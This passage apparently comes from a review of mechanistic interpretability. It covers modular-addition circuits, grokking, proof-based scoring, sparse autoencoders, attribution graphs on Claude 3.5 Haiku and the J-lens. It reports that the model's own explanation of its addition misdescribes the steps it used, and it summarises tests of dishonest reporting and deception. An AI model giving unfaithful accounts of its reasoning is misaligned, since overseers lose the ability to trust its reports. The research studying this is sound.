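The score is 1, the highest possible, for c = 17 and 0.71 for c = 18. For c = 25 it is 0.998, because eight steps of 44.6 degrees come to almost a full turn. With one frequency, the right answer scores only 0.002 higher than 25, so a small inaccuracy anywhere in the network could make 25 score higher.

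The network deals with this by using five frequencies and adding up the scores.

| Candidate | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 (correct) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 25 | 0.998 | −0.990 | 0.819 | 0.986 | −0.418 | 1.40 |
| 33 | 0.994 | 0.962 | 0.341 | 0.945 | −0.651 | 2.59 |

Numbers that are close together at one frequency are usually far apart at another. If all five waves count equally, no wrong candidate scores higher than 33 does, so the right answer now wins by 2.41. (The real network gives the waves somewhat different weights.)

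### The evidence

Nanda and colleagues started from patterns in the weights. Any table of 113 values can be written as a sum of waves at up to 56 frequencies. Only six of these are strong in the embeddings, and the later layers use five. The weights between the hidden layer and the scores can be approximated by ten patterns, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies, with an error below 0.55%.

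The trigonometric identities also imply that the two products in each should have coefficients of equal size. For the cosine at k = 14, the measured coefficients were 44.6 and −43.6. The final scores for all inputs and candidates form a table of about 1.4 million numbers (113 × 113 × 113). A sum of five waves, each with one fitted coefficient, accounts for 95% of the variance in the table.

The team then used ablation, which means deleting or replacing parts of the network. Removing any of the five frequencies from the scores made the network much worse, while removing everything except those five lowered its loss by 70%. For 433 of the 512 hidden units, a simple formula in the sines and cosines of a single frequency reproduced most of the activation. Replacing those activations with the formulas' values raised the loss by only 3% and left the accuracy unchanged. Four more networks, trained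 from other random starting weights, used the same method with three or four frequencies each, but the frequencies differed.

This is much better evidence than either collider study offered, because the team intervened on the network's own activations. It's still slightly odd that the network improves when someone deletes what the explanation leaves out. The deleted parts evidently hurt the network's performance somewhat, so they are part of what it does, and a strictly complete explanation would have to mention them.

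A larger gap concerns the hidden layer, whose units can only replace negative sums with zero. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) objects that Nanda and colleagues never explained how these units produce the products in the identities. The paper fills this gap by interpreting the layer as numerical integration, which approximates an integral by a sum of many small terms.

### Watching the algorithm form

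The explanation also accounts for a strange delayed jump in accuracy during training, which researchers call grokking. Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon got all of these right but did badly on the rest, so it had memorised its examples. Its accuracy on unseen pairs stayed low until about 10,000 passes through the data and then rose quickly to nearly 100%.

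Once the team knew the algorithm, they could look for it in earlier versions of the network. They removed the five frequencies from the scores and measured the loss on the training pairs. This should damage answers computed by rotation but not memorised ones, which are spread over many frequencies. Between passes 1,400 and 9,400 this loss rose steadily, while the network's ordinary loss hardly changed on seen or unseen pairs. So the network was replacing memorised answers with computed ones long before its behaviour changed. The jump came between passes 9,400 and 14,000, as the remains of the memorised solution disappeared. Nanda and colleagues attribute the disappearance to weight decay, a training rule that keeps shrinking the weights and so favours solutions that need smaller ones. Without weight decay or something similar, their networks did not grok.

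In Boge's terms, this removes some how-opacity as well as what-opacity, but only in hindsight. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, notes that researchers typically derive such measures from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier stages. Nanda and colleagues say they cannot predict when the jump will happen. The review also describes a later account by Varma and colleagues, in which a memorising circuit and a generalising circuit compete under weight decay. The team used this account to predict two new effects, "ungrokking" and "semi-grokking", and found both.

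### A different algorithm with the same answers

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) showed in *The Clock and the Pizza* that transformers don't always add this way. They trained networks to add modulo 59 and compared a standard transformer with one whose attention proportions are fixed. Fixed attention can only average the two embeddings, so it cannot help to multiply them as the identities require. The network with fixed attention still learned the task, and it also arranged the numbers on circles.

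Zhong and colleagues call the rotation method the Clock, because anyone who reads a clock face uses it. Three hours after 10 o'clock, the hour hand has turned 90 degrees, from 300 to 390, which is the same position as 30 degrees, or 1 o'clock. The other method, which they call the Pizza, takes the midpoint between the two numbers on the clock face. For 10 and 3, the midpoint lies near the centre at an angle of 15 degrees, and doubling that angle also gives 30 degrees. All pairs with the same sum have their midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network can find the answer by checking which thin slice of the disc contains the midpoint.

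The Pizza method has a weakness that the Clock lacks. The midpoint of 4 and 10 is the exact centre of the face, and so is the midpoint of 1 and 7, although the sums are 2 and 8. The formulas for the scores show the same thing:

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor shrinks all scores when a and b lie nearly opposite each other. For 50 and 80 in the earlier example, it would be 0.63. The factor is the same for every candidate c, so it doesn't change which candidate scores highest. A network that combines several circles can still answer almost every question correctly.

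The two methods give the same answers, but Zhong and colleagues found two differences in how the networks compute them. If a network averages the embeddings of a and b, the same small change to either embedding should have the same effect, whereas the effects usually differ if it multiplies them. On their scale, where 100% means identical effects, the network with fixed attention scored 99% and the standard one 33%. In the network with fixed attention, the score of the correct answer also depended on the distance between a and b, as the Pizza formula requires.

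This study shows that a fairly good fit can be misleading. When the team restricted the fixed-attention network to a single circle, the Pizza formula accounted for 99% of the variance in its scores, but the Clock formula still accounted for 75%. A researcher who had never thought of the Pizza might have taken 75% as decent support for the Clock.

Zhong and colleagues refuted the generalisation of the account to other networks and the idea that circular embeddings are enough to identify the algorithm. They did not refute the account of the original network, and their own standard transformer also behaved like a Clock. Both methods start from circles and produce the same answer, but their intermediate steps represent different things.

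### One description for both

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the Clock and the Pizza are two ways of carrying out the same, more abstract algorithm. They took the idea from the Chinese remainder theorem, a result about finding a number from its remainders. Suppose a number between 0 and 90 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. The first condition allows 3, 10, 17 and so on, and the second allows 10, 23, 36 and so on. Only 10 is on both lists, so the number is 10.

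The theorem needs a modulus that splits into factors, such as 91 = 7 × 13, but 113 is prime. McCracken and colleagues therefore replace the exact lists with what they call approximate cosets, which are lists of numbers that lie close together on the circle at a given frequency. At k = 14, the nearest neighbours of 17 are 9 and 25, then 1 and 33, because each step of eight brings the angle almost back to where it was. A hidden unit with this frequency is active only for numbers in one such neighbourhood. Each frequency narrows the answer down to a neighbourhood, and several together leave one number. For example, the table above shows that 25 and 33 are both close to 17 at k = 14, but 25 is almost opposite 17 at k = 35.

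This account predicts how many frequencies a network needs. McCracken and colleagues prove that the number grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. For a modulus of 113, their formula implies that four randomly chosen frequencies have at least an even chance of keeping every wrong candidate at least 0.4 below the right one. Nanda and colleagues' networks used three to five. McCracken and colleagues also found logarithmic growth over a wide range of moduli in their own networks, which included transformers and networks without attention. When they replaced the first-layer units with single waves, most networks kept their accuracy.

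The explanation is incomplete even for these small networks. Networks with one hidden layer and no trainable embeddings use every available frequency. McCracken and colleagues do not know why adding embeddings or another layer reduces the number to a handful, and they ask whether the networks might be learning something that everybody has missed.

*On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion in a different way. A pair of angles corresponds to a point on a torus, the surface of a doughnut, and the answer corresponds to a point on a circle. The paper hypothesizes that all these networks approximate the same map from torus to circle and differ only in their intermediate representations.

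So is there one algorithm or are there two? It depends on the level of description. The approximate version of the remainder theorem covers more networks than the Clock does, but it says less about each. It gives no prediction of what happens when someone nudges one of the two embeddings, and that is where Clock and Pizza networks differ. Someone who wants to know what such networks have in common should prefer the abstract account, and someone who wants to repair a particular network needs the Clock or the Pizza. (Whether several explanations can fit one and the same network is a separate problem, which comes up later.)

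### Networks that compute group operations

Addition modulo 113 is an example of a group, a set of elements with a rule for combining any two of them, subject to a few conditions. Another example is the set of all 120 ways to reorder five objects, where combining two reorderings means carrying out one after the other. The result depends on which reordering comes first, so the task is harder than addition.

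Chughtai, Chan and Nanda extended the rotation account to such groups in *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023). Matrices can represent the elements of a group, so that multiplying two matrices corresponds to combining two elements. On this account, the network embeds the elements as matrices, multiplies them in its hidden layer and converts the product back into an element. Stander and colleagues then examined networks trained on reorderings of five and six objects. In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023), they argue instead that the networks sort the elements into cosets, the exact counterparts of the neighbourhoods above. They warn that researchers struggle to reach conclusions they can trust even on a task this simple and well understood.

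Both teams were competent and each had several lines of evidence, but they disagreed about networks of the same type on the same task. They had no common way to score an explanation.

### Scoring an explanation by the length of a proof

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) offer a possible score for explanations in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. Their idea is that someone who understands how a network works should be able to prove that it is accurate without trying every input. They trained 151 small transformers to read four numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. The networks were right 99.92% of the time on average.

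The attention layer gives larger numbers more weight, about 3.44 times as much for each increase of one, and copies the numbers to the output in those proportions. The order of the numbers hardly matters. Even if the other three numbers are only one smaller than the largest, the largest gets 3.44/(3.44 + 3), or 53%, of the attention.

A proof in this method is a program that computes a guaranteed minimum accuracy from the network's weights, together with an argument that the guarantee holds. Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by its number of arithmetic operations. Proofs range from showing that the accuracy is at least zero, which requires no computation, to running the network on all 16.8 million inputs, which gives the exact accuracy. The team wrote 102 proof strategies, including the following.

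| Strategy | Operations (rounded) | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| try every input | 2^47, or 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| check only inputs with at most three different numbers | 2^25, or 34 million | 95.3% |
| also treat all sufficiently small numbers as one case | 2^21, or 2 million | 70.2% |
| the same, with cruder estimates of the error | 2^21, or 2 million | 34.9% |

The second strategy uses the mathematical fact that a transformer of this type that gets certain simple inputs right must also get the mixed ones right. It takes about four million times fewer operations than trying every input, and its guarantee is less than five percentage points lower. The third uses the whole explanation, including the fact that small numbers receive little attention. It is another 16 times shorter, but the guarantee falls by 25 points. Gross and colleagues also found that, for proofs of the same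 length, the guarantee tended to be better for networks whose attention came closer to depending on a number's size alone, as it does in the explanation.

Leftover noise prevents short proofs from giving better guarantees. The explanation ignores many small numbers in the weights, and a proof has to cover the worst way they could combine. Suppose there are a hundred errors of 0.01, each equally likely to be positive or negative. Their sum will typically be around 0.1 in size, but without knowing why they don't all have the same sign, one can only guarantee that it is at most 1. When the team simplified three of the network's matrices separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless. The team suspects that there is often no short explanation for why such errors cancel.

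This makes a poor guarantee hard to interpret. The explanation may have missed something, or it may be right about everything that matters while nobody can rule out that the unexplained parts combine in some unlikely way to cause errors. Proof length also doesn't measure whether anyone understands the proof. But it combines brevity and faithfulness in one measurement, so *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends it for assessing causal explanations found by any other method.

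The measurement was useful for the networks that compute group operations. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) tries to reconcile the matrix and coset accounts of these networks. It offers a new explanation, turns both it and earlier explanations into proofs, and finds that the new explanation gives better guarantees from shorter proofs. It also argues that the earlier explanations were incomplete.

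*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) extends the method to crosscoders, which rewrite the activations of several layers as sums of features from a large dictionary. A short proof would treat the features separately, but a hidden unit adds their contributions before applying the ReLU. If one feature contributes 2 to a unit and another contributes −3, treating them separately gives max(2, 0) + max(−3, 0) = 2, whereas the unit computes max(2 − 3, 0) = 0. The paper derives a measure of this error, which shows where explaining the features separately fails.

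### Why arithmetic is a favourable case

The work on modular addition shows that a network with more than 200,000 adjustable numbers can have a short, understandable explanation that holds up when researchers intervene on the network. So having many weights does not by itself rule out an explanation at a higher level than individual weights. But this result does not justify expecting the same of networks in general, because these tasks had advantages that scientific data rarely offer.

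A short rule generates every correct answer, so there was a compact method for the network to learn, and weight decay pushed training towards it. The researchers could also run the network on every possible input. Above all, they had the concepts they needed. Nanda and colleagues could recognise sines and cosines because mathematicians have used them for centuries to describe cyclic patterns. Nobody had described the Pizza algorithm before, but Zhong and colleagues could explain it using circles and midpoints. A network that predicts how proteins fold, by contrast, may rely on quantities that no one has named.

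Without these advantages, even a small network can be hard to explain. In *AlgZoo* (2026), the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organisation, released networks with 8 to 1,408 adjustable numbers, trained on simple algorithmic tasks, as test cases for the field. *AlgZoo* mentions earlier attempts to fully understand networks trained on modular addition and group operations, yet concludes that the field is not close to fully understanding these much smaller networks. ARC's standard is stricter than most, which explains part of the contrast. But if Søgaard were right that no small model is inference-opaque, experts should not have this much trouble understanding a network with 1,408 adjustable numbers.

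Finally, explaining the adding network did not teach anyone anything new about addition. The researchers knew the rule for adding modulo 113 before training began, so they could check every step of their explanation against it. In the sciences, the rule is usually what people want to find out.

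## How do researchers look for the internal reasoning of large networks?

The computation in the adding networks has a short description in terms of sines and cosines. Nobody knows in advance which variables would give a similarly short description of a large language model's computation, so researchers have to find those variables before they can work out which ones affect which others. They developed most of their methods on language models, which read and write text in tokens (words or pieces of words).

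### Why single neurons are poor variables

Researchers can look for a network's reasoning in its individual units, or neurons, but this is harder in language models than in the staircase network. Each hidden unit in the staircase network had one function, whereas most neurons in a language model respond to several unrelated things, which researchers call polysemanticity. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more features (variables in its computation) than it has neurons. Each feature then corresponds to a direction in the space of activations rather than to its own neuron.

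For example, two units can hold three features, A, B and C, if the features point in directions 120 degrees apart:

A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87)

A unit in a later layer reads a feature by using the two numbers of the feature's direction as its weights and replacing negative sums with zero. When only B is present, the reading for B is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.87 × 0.87, or about 1, and the other two readings are 0.

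| Features present | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Reading of A | Reading of B | Reading of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.87 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.87 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A and B | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A, B and C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Unit 1 has the same value for B as for C, so its value can't be used to tell which of them is present. Intervening on unit 1 doesn't test a claim about any one feature either, because setting it to zero erases A and also reduces the readings of B and C by a quarter.

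The last two rows show the drawback of superposition. When two features are present together, each reads at half strength, and when all three are present, they cancel out. But if each feature is present in 1% of inputs, independently of the others, two or more coincide in only about 3 inputs in 10,000, so the network can represent a third feature with only rare mistakes. With thousands of units, a network has room for far more directions that barely interfere with one another.

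### Probes

Researchers who already have a feature in mind can look for its direction with a probe. They collect activations from inputs with and without the property, such as harmful and harmless requests, and fit a linear formula that separates the two sets. In the example above, a probe for B would learn the direction (−0.5, 0.87), although neither unit represents B by itself.

Probes require little computation and are often accurate. Like data planing, however, they detect only quantities that someone has thought to look for. A successful probe also does not show that the network uses the quantity the probe detects, as the idle third unit added to the staircase network illustrated.

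### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder looks for directions without being told what they mean. It is a second network that rewrites an activation vector x as a sum of entries from a large dictionary of directions:

x̂ = f1·d1 + f2·d2 + … + fn·dn

Each d is a direction of length 1, and each f is a strength of zero or more, which the autoencoder computes from x. The dictionary has many more entries than x has numbers. In its simplest form, training minimises

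‖x − x̂‖² + λ·(f1 + f2 + … + fn)

The first term is the reconstruction error, which makes the sum resemble the original activations. The second is the sparsity penalty, which makes the autoencoder use few entries at a time. The constant λ sets the balance between them.

The first term alone is not enough to find A, B and C. Suppose one dictionary contains these three directions and another contains right, left, up and down. Both can reproduce the activation for B exactly, but the first needs only one entry at strength 1, while the second needs 0.5 of left and 0.87 of up, a total of 1.37. If λ is 0.1, the penalties are 0.1 and 0.137, so training favours the first dictionary. The penalty also makes the trained autoencoder understate B slightly, because lowering B's strength to 0.95 adds 0.0025 to the error but reduces the penalty by 0.005.

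The method assumes that the network's real features are rare, and it will produce a sparse dictionary whether or not that is true. A low reconstruction error is also weak evidence that the dictionary is right. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, three of four leading designs explained about 71% of the variance in synthetic data but recovered only 7–9% of the features that the researchers had built into it. (Whether dictionaries are stable from one training run to the next is a question for later.)

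### Transcoders and attribution graphs

A dictionary lists variables but not the steps that connect them. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, looked for those steps with a related tool, the transcoder. An autoencoder reconstructs activations at one place in the network, whereas a transcoder predicts a hidden layer's output from its input, so it can replace the layer. Both use only a few features at a time. In the version the team used, each feature reads from one layer and can write to all later ones.

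Training again minimises a reconstruction error plus a sparsity penalty. The penalty uses the function tanh, which rises at first and then levels off near 1. A strongly active feature therefore adds little more to the penalty than a moderately active one, so the penalty approximates a count of the active features. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small language model that Anthropic released in October 2024, the largest transcoder had 30 million features. On average, 235 of them were active per token, and the normalised reconstruction error was 21.7%.

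When Ameisen and colleagues replaced all hidden layers of a smaller, 18-layer model with transcoder features, its most likely next token stayed the same for half of the test prompts. To avoid easy cases, they chose prompts that the model got right with less than 80% confidence. Half is impressive for a complete substitution, but too low for a faithful copy. So for each prompt they study, they add error terms equal to the difference between the real output and the features' output. They also fix the attention proportions at the values that the model used on that prompt. The output then matches exactly, but this is no evidence for the features, because the error terms would correct the output however inaccurate the features were.

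With these parts fixed, the effect of one feature on another is simple to calculate. If a feature has an activation of 3 and its connection to a later feature has a weight of 0.4, it contributes 1.2 to that feature's input. An attribution graph shows these contributions for one prompt, from the input tokens to the answer. Even a short prompt can produce millions of contributions. An automatic procedure removes the least influential features, which typically cuts the number of features by a factor of ten and reduces the behaviour explained by 20%. Researchers then label the remaining features by looking at texts that activate them, and group similar ones by hand.

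The graph describes the substitute model, so the team has to test it by changing features in the original. For pairs of features, the influence shown in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of deleting the earlier feature. One layer after an intervention, the changes in the two models pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction), but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. A graph can therefore be wrong about a long chain of influences even when each link is roughly right.

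### A state capital in two steps

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. In one example, they asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered Austin. The model could have memorised the connection between the two cities or worked out Texas first.

The graph contained both routes. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to promote Austin, and there was also a direct connection from Dallas to Austin. When the team suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model output other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, it output something that wasn't a capital. In the most convincing test, they replaced the Texas features with California features taken from a prompt about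 Oakland, and the model output Sacramento.

This is the same kind of test as the swap between two runs of the staircase network. A memorised link between Dallas and Austin could not by itself have produced Sacramento. Inserting places that were not US states took a stronger intervention, and the team suggests that these places fit less naturally into the mechanism.

Less expectedly, the team found that the model sometimes plans a rhyme before writing the line. After a line ending in "grab it", features for "rabbit" were active before the model began the next line, and suppressing them changed the words leading up to the rhyme. When the team inserted features for a chosen final word into 25 other poems, the model ended its line with that word in 70% of cases. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because the model doesn't always plan or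 because the transcoder missed the features.

### How a language model adds 36 and 59

When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, it uses two main paths at once. In one, a feature that responds to a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 promotes answers ending in 5. In the other, features for adding something near 36 to something near 60 lead to the estimate that the sum is near 92. The model answers 95, the only number near 92 that ends in 5.

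The feature for 6 and 9 works like an entry in a memorised table, and the network needs such entries for a mathematical reason. The input to a feature is the sum of a constant and a separate contribution from each number. The inputs for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 therefore have the same total as the inputs for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. If a feature is active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, it must also be active for at least one of 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, neither of which equals 5. So no feature can recognise "the sum is 5" directly from the two numbers. A single unit could not predict the staircase lamp for the same reason.

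Ameisen and colleagues plotted each feature's activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, so their labels do not depend on a few examples. They also suppressed one group of features at a time while the model added 36 and 59. Without the features for a final 6, the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 in the last place. Without the features for a final 9, it answered 91, although the same reasoning would give 92, and the team warns against reading too much into these numbers. The 98 would also fit ordinary column addition, since 9 + 9 carries a one just as 6 + 9 does. However, the features for the approximate size stayed mostly intact when the team disrupted those for the last digits. This is better evidence that the model uses separate paths for the two, because in column addition the tens depend on the carry from the last digits.

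When the model was asked how it got 95, its reply described adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. Lindsey and colleagues traced how the model had produced 95 in that same conversation and found the same features as before. They explain that the model learns to describe addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learns to add by a separate process. The method in the reply gives the right result for every sum, so the explanation is behaviourally faithful, in Ayonrinde and Jaburi's terms, but it is wrong about the steps the model used.

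The table feature was also active in text that the team had not planned to study. One example was a list of astronomical observations where the next one was due to end at minute 45, and another was a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume came out in 1960, so the publication year of volume 36 is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When the team replaced the feature for 6 and 9 with one for 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998.

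### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The cases they published come from that quarter, and even these accounts cover only a small fraction of what the model does.

The graphs' largest omission is attention. They show what information moves from one token to another, but not why, because the attention proportions are fixed in advance. In a French prompt asking for the opposite of "small", the features for "opposite" seemed to act mainly by changing where the model directs its attention, a crucial step that the graph could not show. The graphs also don't show what causes the error terms, which nobody can interpret.

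Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a public version of the method, so outsiders can try it on models whose weights anyone can download.

### Descriptions written by a second model

Labelling features by hand is slow, so researchers also use language models to write the labels. Ameisen and colleagues sometimes started from automatic labels but generally found human ones more reliable. More ambitious methods describe an entire activation vector in a sentence or two. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, distinguish three such methods. The first inserts the activations into a prompt that asks the model itself to describe their meaning. The second trains a separate model to answer questions about activations. The third trains one model to turn activations into text and another to recover the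 activations from that text.

Such descriptions can express relations between concepts, which a list of features cannot. But Gurnee and colleagues warn that they take more computation and may contain claims with no basis in the activations. The third version has a partial safeguard, because the second model cannot recover the activations from a description that leaves out too much. People could still misread the text, since the two models could end up using words differently from people. A fluent description is therefore a hypothesis that researchers must test by intervention, just like a label on a feature.

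### Reading activations through the model's own vocabulary

Gurnee and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, developed a cheaper method that needs no second model, the Jacobian lens or J-lens. They ask which words an activation would, on average, make the model more likely to say, now or later in the text. For each layer ℓ, they calculate

J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ

Here h_ℓ is the activation vector in layer ℓ, and h_final is the vector in the last layer, at the same position or a later one. The derivative measures how a small change in layer ℓ would change the last layer. The team averages this derivative over positions and over a thousand texts. The model has a fixed matrix that turns the last layer's vector into a score for each token. Multiplying J by this matrix gives each token in the vocabulary its own direction in layer ℓ.

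Averaging over many texts keeps the model's general disposition to name a concept, whereas a derivative from one text mixes that disposition with whatever the model is doing with the concept in that text.

The team intervenes by swapping the strengths of two of these directions and leaving the rest of the activation unchanged. If an activation contains 3 of "spider" and 0 of "ant", it contains 0 of "spider" and 3 of "ant" after the swap. In one example, the team asked the model for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The word "spider" appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer, but it showed up in the lens in the middle layers. After the swap, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

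The team tested 50 of these two-step questions, choosing each replacement at random from the same category. The exchange produced the appropriate new answer in 70% of cases for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and in 54% for the smaller Haiku 4.5. The direction for "ant" might already contain some "6", so the team also exchanged the answers directly. Exchanging the animals took effect earlier in the network, by about 17% of its depth, which suggests that the model uses the animal before it has computed the answer.

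Swapping directions had no effect on other tasks. In one, the team gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and swapped the directions for "Spanish" and "French" while the model processed the question.

| Task | Normal answer | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| name a famous author in the passage's language | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| name the currency before the euro | peseta | franc |
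| continue the passage | fluent Spanish | fluent Spanish |
| does the passage change language partway? | yes | yes |

Across eight passages, the name of the language appeared in the lens about equally often whatever the task, but it affected only some of the answers. Reading the activations alone would not have revealed this difference.

The directions that the lens finds account for at most 10% of the variance in the activations, and around 25 of them are active at a time. Their effect on two-step reasoning is disproportionately large. In a test with 90 two-step questions, the team used a different method to find the direction for the intermediate concept, then split it into a part that the lens could express and a remainder. Swapping the first part changed the answer in 61% of cases. Swapping the remainder, which carried most of the variance, changed it in 28%, or 6% when the team kept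 the concept from re-entering the first part. When the team deleted the ten strongest lens directions at each position across many layers, the model could barely do two-step reasoning, but it still classified sentences and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before.

Gurnee and colleagues compare this to the global workspace theory in neuroscience, which holds that the brain makes a small part of its information available to many processes at once and handles the rest automatically. From this comparison they predicted that if a model reasons with the concepts it is ready to name, training that changes what it would say if interrupted should also change what it does without interruption. They trained Haiku 4.5 to give ethical reflections when interrupted during a task and asked for them. They tested it without interruptions on reports in which an earlier step had fabricated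 a software bug. Its dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07, on a scale from 0 to 1. Deleting the lens directions for words about ethics and reflection raised the score to 0.22. On a second test, of deception in role-play, the same deletion reversed only part of the improvement.

The team claims less than the word "workspace" may suggest. They take no position on whether the model has experiences, and they do not claim that it reproduces the brain's architecture, which relies on loops that a transformer lacks within a single pass. They do not know how a concept enters the workspace, and some readouts make no sense to them. The lens cannot show how concepts relate to one another, so "spider", "legs" and "eight" appear only as a list. The team also does not claim that monitoring the workspace would reveal every harmful plan.

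Most of the evidence comes from Anthropic's study of its own models. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), two neuroscientists who helped develop the workspace theory, wrote an outside commentary on it, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, and Anthropic's team revised its report partly in response to their questions. Hugging Face's *J-Space* works through a small example on an open model and notes that the result does not show whether Claude has subjective experiences.

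### Are the features useful for anything?

If sparse autoencoders find the variables that a network uses, those variables should help with practical tasks. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in 2025 by trying to detect harmful intent in users' requests, including kinds of request that the detector had not seen in training. Detectors built on autoencoder features did worse than ordinary linear probes. The team made basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority for the time being, and said that probes work very well and take little computation.

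Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, reached a similar conclusion from a broader set of tests. Classifiers built on autoencoder features did not consistently beat simpler ones, even under difficult conditions where the team had expected them to. The features seemed to help find misleading correlations and faulty data, but simple methods then did about as well. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the team admits that they were repeatedly misled by promising results until they looked for a strong enough method to compare against. They add that reconstruction error may be a poor guide to usefulness.

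Some results have been positive. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* cites earlier studies in which features helped remove bias from a classifier, find undesirable preferences in a model that scores answers, and stop a language model from writing a certain kind of code. But each study looked at a single example, and they differed in how carefully they compared the features with other methods.

Defenders of interpretability reply that detecting harmful intent was a poor test. It examined whether a classifier generalises better when it relies on a few sensible concepts, which could be false even if the features are real. There was also little reason to expect an advantage on a task for which probes already work well. Lindsey and colleagues argue more generally that a probe may be enough to test a hypothesis, but coming up with one is often the hardest part of research, and features can suggest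 ideas that nobody had. They say that many of their findings surprised them, though they concede that they did not write down their expectations beforehand.

The defenders are right that a task with labelled examples favours probes, because the labels already specify what to look for. But this does not account for the work on misleading correlations and faulty data, where the aim was to discover something unexpected and simple methods still did as well. A method can also fail to beat a probe and still explain something about the model, since a correct account of how a model adds need not help anyone detect harmful requests. The negative results do refute the assumption that a dictionary with low error and readable labels must be a good inventory of the network's variables.

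### Comparing the results with the four tests

The methods produce different kinds of output, few of which count as explanations by the four tests set out earlier. The table gives a rough judgement of each.

| Output | Shorter? | Faithful under intervention? | Predictive on new inputs? | Intelligible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| probe | yes | not tested by reading alone | for one property | yes |
| dictionary of features | hardly, with millions of entries | only for features that someone has tested | gives no rule for the output | for many entries |
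| full attribution graph | no | roughly, over short distances | no, it covers one prompt | barely |
| simplified account of the state capital or the sum | yes | largely | in part | yes |
| description by a second model | yes | unknown until someone tests it | unknown until someone tests it | yes |
| J-lens words combined with swaps | yes | for most two-step questions | in part | yes, when the words make sense |

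The simplified accounts of how the network finds a state capital and adds two numbers come closest. They name intermediate steps, and changing a step usually changes the answer as expected. Lindsey and colleagues fixed their labels and groupings before measuring the interventions' effects, which made it harder to fit the explanation to the results. The account of addition does best on new inputs, because the plots cover every two-digit sum and the same feature explained the year in a citation.

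The J-lens results have the advantage of including success rates for whole sets of questions, which also show how much is missing. When the team swapped one country, month, animal or number for another across 16 kinds of question, 76 of 192 attempts gave the expected answer. Doubling the strength of the swap raised this to 101. Most failures involved concepts that were only weakly present in the lens before the swap, especially number words.

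Like a trace of the arithmetic, a full graph covers only one input, so each new prompt needs its own graph with new error terms and attention proportions. A person has to simplify the graph and identify what carries over to other prompts, and the team reports that this works about a quarter of the time.

The J-lens also depends on the model having words for its intermediate steps. In one example, Sonnet 4.5 read a raw protein sequence, and the lens showed words for the protein's biological function, which biologists had already named. Even a concept such as "prompt injection", which takes two tokens, appears in the lens only as separate pieces. A network that sorts particle collisions outputs one score and has no vocabulary, so its users would have to find and name its variables some other way.

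## Can interpretability teach scientists something they did not know?

Scientists already knew most of what interpretability has found in scientific networks. When a network has a feature for a binding site or a spring constant, researchers recognise it because they already have a term for it. Finding such a feature is useful evidence about the network, but it tells a biologist little about proteins. Learning something new from a network is harder, partly because nobody can say in advance what to look for. Only a few studies claim to have done it.

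### Known biology in protein and genome models

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters, one for each of the 20 common kinds. A protein language model learns by predicting hidden letters from the rest of the string. ESM-2, a widely used family of these models, receives only sequences during training, with no information about a protein's shape or function. If an ESM-2 model's activations carry information about binding sites, the model must have learned it from regularities in the sequences.

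Simon and Zou (2024), in *InterPLM*, trained sparse autoencoders on the layers of ESM-2 and compared the resulting features with Swiss-Prot, a database in which experts record what the parts of a protein do. They scored each match with a measure called F1:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a binding site covers ten amino acids, and a feature is active on eight, six of which belong to the site. The feature's precision is 6/8 (0.75) and its recall is 6/10 (0.6). Its F1 score, which would be 1 for a perfect match, is 0.67.

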